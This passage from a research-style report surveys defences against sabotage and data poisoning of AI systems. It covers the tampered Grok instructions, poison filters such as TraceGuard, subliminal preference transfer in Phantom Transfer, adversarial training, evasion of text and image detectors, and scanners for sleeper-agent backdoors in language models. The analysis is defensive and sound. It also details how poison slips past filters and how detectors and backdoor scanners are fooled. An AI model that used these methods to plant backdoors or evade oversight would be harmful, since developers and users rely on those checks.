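The closest case to deliberate sabotage of a finished generator involves Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2025 it began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the instructions that accompany every prompt, but it did not name the person or publish evidence that others could check. The change seems to have been meant to promote a political view. Users noticed it within hours because the replies were so out of place.

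The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such sabotage is rare. Nearly all the attacks above were discovered through a side effect, such as a slow login, a busy processor or a crash. A watermark tool that skips one picture in 100 would have no such side effect. Companies also have little reason to publicise the sabotage they find. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but made no public statement until the rumours spread in October.

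## Tests of defences: data filtering, adversarial training, audits and safer design

Developers can act against sabotage before a side effect reveals it. They can filter the training data, train the model in a way that resists tampering, scan the finished model, and check the software around it.

### Filtering the data

Ordinary data cleaning removes poison that looks odd. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), researchers used undisguised poison to plant a backdoor in language models, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of the poison low quality.

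Filters are much worse at separating poisoned pages from clean ones when the poison reads like ordinary text. In tests by Graf and colleagues, an open dataset's filters kept 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments and 7.2% of the same kind of page with its original comments. The filters removed most of the poison because they remove most pages of this kind, poisoned or not. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because pages that share a comment still differ in the rest of their text.

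Graf and colleagues suggest checking where text comes from. A developer could remove comments before training, give less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, or compare copies of a page from different dates and treat new comments as suspect. They did not test these ideas. All three target outsiders, so none would stop the dog breeder, who owns the page. Similarly, the hashes that some dataset makers now publish can show whether a picture has changed since it was listed, but not whether it was clean to begin with.

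Outlier detection looks for unusual examples instead of unreliable sources. One version discards examples with a high training loss, on the theory that a model learns poison more slowly than clean data. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 1% of them poisoned. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random. The poison taught the model to refuse certain requests, and models learn refusals easily.

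### Looking for what the poison has in common

A small amount of poison can change a model only if the poisoned examples push it in the same direction, so they probably have something in common. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, built a filter for captioned pictures on this idea. It works before training and does not need to know the attack or the poison rate:

1. Ready-made encoders turn every picture and every text into numbers, and the program finds the ten most similar pictures and the ten most similar texts for each example.
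2. It calculates six measurements for each example. Some compare an example's neighbours among the pictures with its neighbours among the texts. Others look for phrases that recur across the dataset, or that make a text fit its picture's neighbours worse.
3. It ranks the examples in several ways and looks for those that come near the top of more than one ranking.
4. It refines this group using shared phrases or a sudden drop in the measurements, and removes it.

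One of the six measurements is

S(i) = (1/*k*) · Σ sim( text *i*, text *j* )

where the sum covers the *k* pictures most similar to picture *i*, and sim is the similarity of two texts. If the ten pictures most like a certain photograph all have captions about dogs, but its own caption is about cats, S is low. A low value can also be innocent, for example when a photograph shows something rare. This is why the filter relies on agreement between rankings.

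Li and colleagues tested the TraceGuard filter on 19 attacks against models that match pictures with text or describe pictures. It removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. When models were trained on data filtered by TraceGuard, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time, although one of those had barely worked even without filtering.

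Even a high removal rate can leave enough poison for an attack to work. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a separate test, removing every poisoned example cut the success rate to 1.6%. The experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a filter can make an attack harder without ruling it out. If an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents to get through and the filter stops 98%, the attacker has to submit 12,500, which is 50 times as many.

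TraceGuard's main weakness is at low poison rates. In Li and colleagues' tests of an attack called BadCLIP++, the filter missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%. An attacker who poisons web data would usually control far less than 5% of the data. Attackers who know how the filter works can also evade it. With another attack, using two alternative wordings in the poison cut the share that the filter caught to 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. But a more elaborate disguise, which hid 99% of the poison in BadCLIP++, weakened the attack so much that it succeeded only 8% of the time even without a filter.

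The filter also removed 5–10% of the data in clean datasets from a single source and 20% of the data in a clean mixture of sources, which is closer to a web dataset. None of the 19 attacks targeted an image generator, so the results do not show whether the filter would detect Nightshade. LightShed detects Nightshade, but only because it was trained on Nightshade's output.

### Poison that looks ordinary

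Some poisoned examples contain nothing that a filter could reasonably flag. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test in which researchers hid 100 poisoned examples, all plausible questions and answers, among 5,040 clean ones about mathematics. They tried three anomaly detectors and an AI judge. Most versions of these filters found none of the poisoned examples.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, gave the defenders even more help. They told one language model, the teacher, to love a certain person, country or religion and to answer 52,000 everyday prompts concisely. They then removed every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed even slightly favourable to it. The remaining answers were harmless, such as a one-line definition of a piece of software. Other models trained on these answers still became more favourable to the subject.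 For example, when the teacher had been told to love the United Kingdom, they were much more likely to name it as their favourite country.

The effect carried over between models from different companies. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn subtle associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, but they have not identified the features responsible.

The researchers tried eleven filters and other treatments of the data, several of which had stopped standard attacks. A word-frequency filter and an AI judge both caught every example with a conspicuous trigger word, but neither caught more than 6% of the new poison, even when the researchers told the judge exactly how the attack worked. The next table shows the results averaged over four subjects and two versions of GPT-4.1.

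| Treatment of the poisoned data | Answers that named the teacher's subject |
| --- | --- |
| Random removal of 10% | 58% |
| Removal by an AI judge that knows the attack | 51% |
| Rewriting of every answer by another model | 36% |

Rewriting did better than the AI judge, but not reliably. It cut the rate from 78% to 24% for one combination of model and subject, but the rate rose from 36% to 52% for another. On GPT-4.1 Mini, a classifier trained on samples of the poison did about as well as rewriting but stopped the attack for only one of the four subjects.

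This attack needs far more access than the ones that require 250 documents, because the datasets in the main experiments were entirely poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues diluted the poison, success depended on the share of poisoned data, unlike in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues. The threat is therefore a supplier who provides a whole fine-tuning dataset, and a developer could limit it by mixing data from several suppliers. The poisoned answers were all short, so the method is less suitable for datasets with long answers.

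### Adversarial training

The objective of adversarial training has two parts that work against each other:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *x* for a training example, *y* for its label and L for the loss. The inner part searches for the alteration δ, no larger than ε, that makes the model's error as large as possible. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that altered example. For a detector, the program might find the faint noise that makes an AI-generated image of a corgi most likely to pass as a photograph, then train the detector to classify the noisy image as AI-made.

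The formula was designed to prevent evasion, but it also gives some protection against one kind of poison. If an attacker alters training pictures by no more than ε and leaves their labels correct, the inner search can reach the clean original of each picture. Training therefore reduces a worst-case loss that is at least as large as the loss on the clean picture. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) used this argument in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues went further by generating new poison during training and teaching the model to ignore it.

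Both results are old, and the protection has since proved incomplete. *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced poison that reduces the accuracy of even adversarially trained models. A more recent variant of adversarial training alters a language model's internal signals instead of its input. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this helped remove backdoors from the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

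A detector that resists evasion may still be easy to poison, because the formula treats every label as correct. If an attacker adds a trigger to fakes and labels them "real", the inner search finds the alteration that makes these pictures look most fake, and the outer part trains the detector to call them real anyway, which reinforces the false label. An attacker can also use a trigger larger than ε or change the training code. A good score on altered pictures is therefore not evidence that a detector's training data was clean.

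### Training a detector on disguised text

Pangram Labs, which sells an AI-text detector, tested a simpler form of this training in *DAMAGE*. The company studied 19 online tools that reword text, most of them "humanizers" sold to students who want to hide their use of AI. It ran both human and AI essays through the better tools and added the results to the training data with their original labels. Reworded human essays were still labelled human, so the detector could not learn to treat rewording itself as a sign of AI.

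At its standard threshold, the detector's true positive rate on disguised AI essays rose from 73% to 97%, but its false positive rate on human essays rose from 0.3% to 3.4%. For 1,000 students who wrote their own essays, that means 34 false accusations instead of three. When the researchers set both versions to a false positive rate of 5%, the old one caught 95.7% of the disguised essays and the new one 98.3%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from flagging text more readily. Also training on output from the worst tools, which is often nonsense, raised the false positive rate to 6%.

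Pangram Labs also built a humanizer to defeat its own detector by fine-tuning GPT-4o on essays the detector had missed. The detector still caught 93% of the output. A determined opponent could repeat that process many times, which the company did not try. The detector's training data also depends on outside services, so the owner of a humanizer could poison it.

RADAR, an older detector, fits the formula above more closely, because its makers trained it against a paraphrasing program that was learning to fool it. In tests by Shill and Nandi, this training did not protect it against other alterations. Inserting invisible characters, or swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, reduced its true positive rate to zero.

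### Altered pictures as a test

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) applied the inner half of the formula to 4,800 photographs and 19,200 AI-made pictures, searching for small changes that would increase the average error of seven detectors at once. They released 216,000 altered pictures publicly, which developers can use to test other detectors.

Changes to a picture are more likely to fool an unfamiliar detector if they were designed against several detectors at once. Eddoubi and colleagues found that changes designed for a single detector mostly fooled others with a similar design and barely affected the rest. When they designed the changes for six of their seven detectors, the remaining one always did much worse. Random noise within the same limits had far less effect, so damage to the pictures alone does not explain the results.

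They also tested nine detectors that had not been used to make the collection, and all nine got worse. The measure is again AUC, on which guessing would score 50%. At medium strength, AUC fell from 89% to 67% for a detector called DDD, from 93% to 34% for DDA and from 78% to 15% for OmniAID. A score far below 50% means the detector usually got the two kinds the wrong way round.

At that strength the changes are measurable and may be visible, and the collection stores the pictures without the lossy compression that a social network would apply. An attacker might therefore do worse in practice. But an attacker who has the detector's weights can do better, and in tests with that access the AUC of each of the original seven detectors fell to 5% or less. Eddoubi and colleagues stress that their test can show that a detector is weak but cannot prove that it is strong. Passing is especially poor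 evidence of strength for a detector trained on the collection, which may have learned to resist only those particular changes.

### When only the fakes are altered

The altered pictures in *RAID* include real photographs, but tests of text detectors often alter only the AI-made text and compare it with untouched human writing. In October 2026 Shill and Nandi showed how misleading this can be by making the same alterations to both kinds of text. They tested nine detectors on two datasets, setting each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts.

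The clearest example is a simple detector that measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Its AUC was 75% on unaltered text and rose to almost 100% when the researchers inserted invisible characters into the AI text. The detector was reacting to the characters, so the higher score was not evidence of robustness. When the researchers inserted them into the human text too, the AUC fell to 58% and the detector flagged 98% of the human texts as AI-made. People can introduce these characters into their writing without knowing it, for example through formatting.

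Across both datasets, the researchers compared 162 combinations of detector and alteration. Altering only the AI text seemed to improve the AUC in 39 of them, but none of these improvements remained significant when the researchers altered the human text too.

AUC can also mislead because it averages over every possible threshold. When Shill and Nandi had a program reword the AI text, the AUC of a detector called Binoculars rose from 85% to 93%. Yet at the threshold that flags 1% of human texts, the share of AI texts it caught fell from 74% to 68%. The published tests of *DAMAGE* report how often the detector flagged untouched human essays, but not how often it flagged human essays that had been through a humanizer.

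Some of these alterations are easy to undo. Deleting invisible characters before detection reduced the simple detector's false positive rate from 98% to 1%. The researchers used a table of 47 substitutions to reverse lookalike letters. A much larger standard table worked less well and increased false positives for four of the nine detectors, because it also changed characters in normal text. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut the true positive rate of Binoculars from 74% to 30%, and nothing undid those replacements.

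### Measuring how much poison a pipeline resists

Developers can also measure how easily their own training would pick up a backdoor. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) proposed a test that does not require knowing the attack. The developer plants a backdoor that is very easy to learn, with a trigger covering about 5% of each input, and raises the share of poisoned training data until the model learns it. Realistic triggers are smaller or more complex and should require more poisoned data, so the result is a rough lower limit on how much an attacker would need.

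The next step is to search for training settings that raise this limit, such as a different learning rate or random errors in the labels. Developers already run such searches to improve accuracy. The table shows how many poisoned examples it took for the easy backdoor to reach half its full strength, calculated from the reported poison rates.

| Task | Before the search | After the search | Accuracy on the normal task |
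| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3 | 16 | 89.3% → 86.5% |
| ImageNet (object recognition) | about 50 | about 130 | 57.9% → 54.6% |
| Recognising smiles | about 50 | about 200 | 92.8% → 91.4% |
| Judging whether one text implies another | 10 | 39 | 70.2% → 68.9% |

The best settings made these models 2.5 to 5 times as hard to poison, which is little protection against someone who can upload pictures automatically. The measurement is still useful, because a developer who learns that three pictures out of 50,000 are enough to poison a model has a good reason to limit how many examples each contributor can supply.

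The models are small and old by today's standards, but training settings matter in newer ones too. Changing the learning rate made a similar difference in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 459 models for a typical search, but nobody could afford to pretrain a large generator that many times. A developer could run the search on small models instead, but it is unknown whether the best settings for those would also be best for a large one.

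Attacks on the training code are outside the method's scope, and someone who controls the loss code could undo any benefit from better settings.

### Scanning the finished model

Someone who downloads a model cannot choose how it was trained, but can examine its weights. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research on a scanner to check them for backdoors. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise unusual training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner gets the model to produce text that may come from its training data, looks for recurring strings, and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger changes the model's output and draws an unusual share of its attention, the mechanism by which the model weighs the words in its input.

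The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had backdoors producing a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The tested models had up to 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner with a 20% false positive rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models. On a site with millions of models, even a 1% rate would mean tens of thousands of false alarms.

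The scanner is best at finding a fixed string and may find little when a backdoor responds to meaning instead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that reacts to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, which is the scanner's first step. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. They did not test the complete scanner, but its later steps depend on what the first step finds.

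AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* describes two practical limits of the scanner. It needs the model's weights, so customers cannot use it on a model available to them only through a company's service. It also does not repair the models it flags, so the main option after an alarm is to discard the model.

Auditors can also question a model. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models about their favourite things and had an AI judge look for anything odd in the answers. When a model's preference for Ronald Reagan needed no trigger, the judge raised concerns in every evaluation, but it also did so in 30% of evaluations of the clean model. Questioning worked much less well on models that showed their preference only after a trigger. Petri, an automatic auditing program that holds long conversations with a model, gave the poisoned and clean models similar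 scores.

A backdoor may be easier to detect as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment in which a simple classifier used a model's internal signals to detect when the model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 99%. The researchers had built these backdoors themselves, and an attacker who deliberately hides one may make it harder to detect. The cryptographic proofs described earlier show that, for some kinds of model, no efficient inspection can succeed.

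### Checking the code

Scanning a model's weights would not reveal a bug in the software that loads the data or adds the watermark. The usual protection is code review, which requires a maintainer who did not write a change to approve it. In the study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an extra path in a network. At that rate, two independent reviewers would both miss it about 40% of the time. Review also fails if the attacker becomes a maintainer, as happened at XZ Utils.

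Better automatic tests would help detect tampering with training code. Popular libraries once checked only the shape of the loss, and a poisoned loss passes that check. A test that runs a small model on a fixed batch and compares the loss with a stored value would fail if somebody had added a second task to the loss, provided that task was active during the test. If the examples in the batch had different lengths, the same test would have exposed the averaging error that went uncorrected in training software for three years. A careful saboteur could make the code behave normally on a fixed batch, so some batches should change between runs, with an independent program calculating the expected loss.

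Reproducible builds let outsiders check that a finished package, which is what people usually install, matches the source code that reviewers read. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source gets exactly the same package, so an independent group can rebuild the package and compare the two. This check would have exposed the attacks on XZ Utils and Ultralytics, because in both cases the package contained malicious code that was missing from the public source. It would not expose a bug in the source itself.

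Trained weights are much harder to check this way. Two honest training runs usually produce slightly different weights, and repeating a large run would cost as much as the original. Users therefore depend on digital signatures, which show who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since. If the account by Tian Keyu's former colleagues is right, comparing the damaged text encoder with its published hash would have revealed the damage immediately and saved weeks of adjusting settings. But a signature doesn't show whether the supplier was honest, and an attacker who steals the signing key can also sign tampered files.

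Safe file formats such as SafeTensors do not protect against poisoned weights, but they do protect the computer, which makes it harder for an intruder to reach the training data. A format that is safe to load can still carry harmful text, as the malicious GGUF files of November 2026 did.

### Testing a watermark from end to end

A provider can check a watermark by regularly generating pictures and running the detection tool on them, as a user did with Hugging Face's hosted SDXL. The test should use pictures exactly as customers receive them, since compression or later processing can destroy the mark. If the embedding tool skips one picture in 100, a test of 300 pictures has a 95% chance of including at least one unmarked picture.

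A fixed set of test pictures is needed to check changes to the detection tool. For the 48-bit test described earlier, which flags a picture at 41 matching bits, two pictures, one matching on exactly 40 bits and the other on exactly 41, would be enough to reveal any change to the threshold. The tool should flag only the picture with 41 matching bits.

Recording the exact scores reveals even more. In the example of a poisoned comparison set for SynthID-Image, the p-value of a typical marked picture would rise from about 0.01% to about 0.11%. A test that recorded only whether the tool flagged the picture might miss this elevenfold change, since about half of marked pictures would still be flagged.

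These figures are calculated from the tests, and there seems to be no published trial with a real saboteur. A saboteur who knew the test pictures could make the tool treat them correctly, so the provider should keep some secret and add new ones. The method would also miss a backdoor such as GhostVAE, which has no effect without its trigger and resisted most of the defences tried on it.

### Official guidance

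US government guidance recommends many of these steps. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain advise developers to record where their data comes from, check it against cryptographic hashes, and digitally sign later changes. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) tells developers to examine data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training on it.

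The advice is sound, but checking hashes and signatures is easier than finding poisoned data. A hash either matches or does not, but no filter separates ordinary-looking poisoned examples from clean ones as clearly, so a developer can examine the data as instructed and still miss them.

The table lists the main defences and the attacks they address. It includes voting-based certificates and filters trained on known poisoned data, which earlier experiments covered.

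| Defence | Attacks it addresses | Attacks it misses | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality filters | Gibberish and other odd-looking poison | Poison that reads like ordinary content | Loss of much harmless data |
| Outlier filters such as TraceGuard | Poisoned picture–text pairs with a shared pattern | Low poison rates, varied patterns | 5–20% of a clean dataset |
| Filters trained on known poison, such as LightShed | Public tools such as Nightshade | Private methods | Training a separate network |
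| Source checks and hashes | Anonymous comments, lapsed domains | Poison from the original owner or supplier | Loss of pages and pictures that changed innocently |
| Certificates from voting | A limited number of poisoned examples in a classifier | Most poison in image generators, tampered code | Many models to train and run, lower accuracy |
| Adversarial training of detectors | Evasion of the kinds used in training | Mislabelled poison, new kinds of alteration | More computing, often more false positives |
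| Resistance tests such as Mithridates | Backdoors planted with very little poison | Tampered code or weights | Hundreds of training runs, 1–3 points of accuracy |
| Backdoor scanners | Fixed triggers in downloadable language models | Triggers based on meaning, models behind a service | Discarding flagged models |
| Code review and tests of exact values | Bugs in the source code | Bugs that stay inactive during tests | Maintainers' time |
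| Reproducible builds | Malicious code added only to the package | Bugs in the source, poisoned weights | Work to make builds identical |
| Signed models and datasets | Changes made after release | Dishonest suppliers, stolen keys | Managing keys |
| Safe file formats | Malware that runs when a program loads a model | Poisoned weights, harmful text in the file | Converting old files |
| End-to-end watermark tests | Missing marks, changed thresholds | Backdoors with a secret trigger | Regular testing with secret and new pictures |
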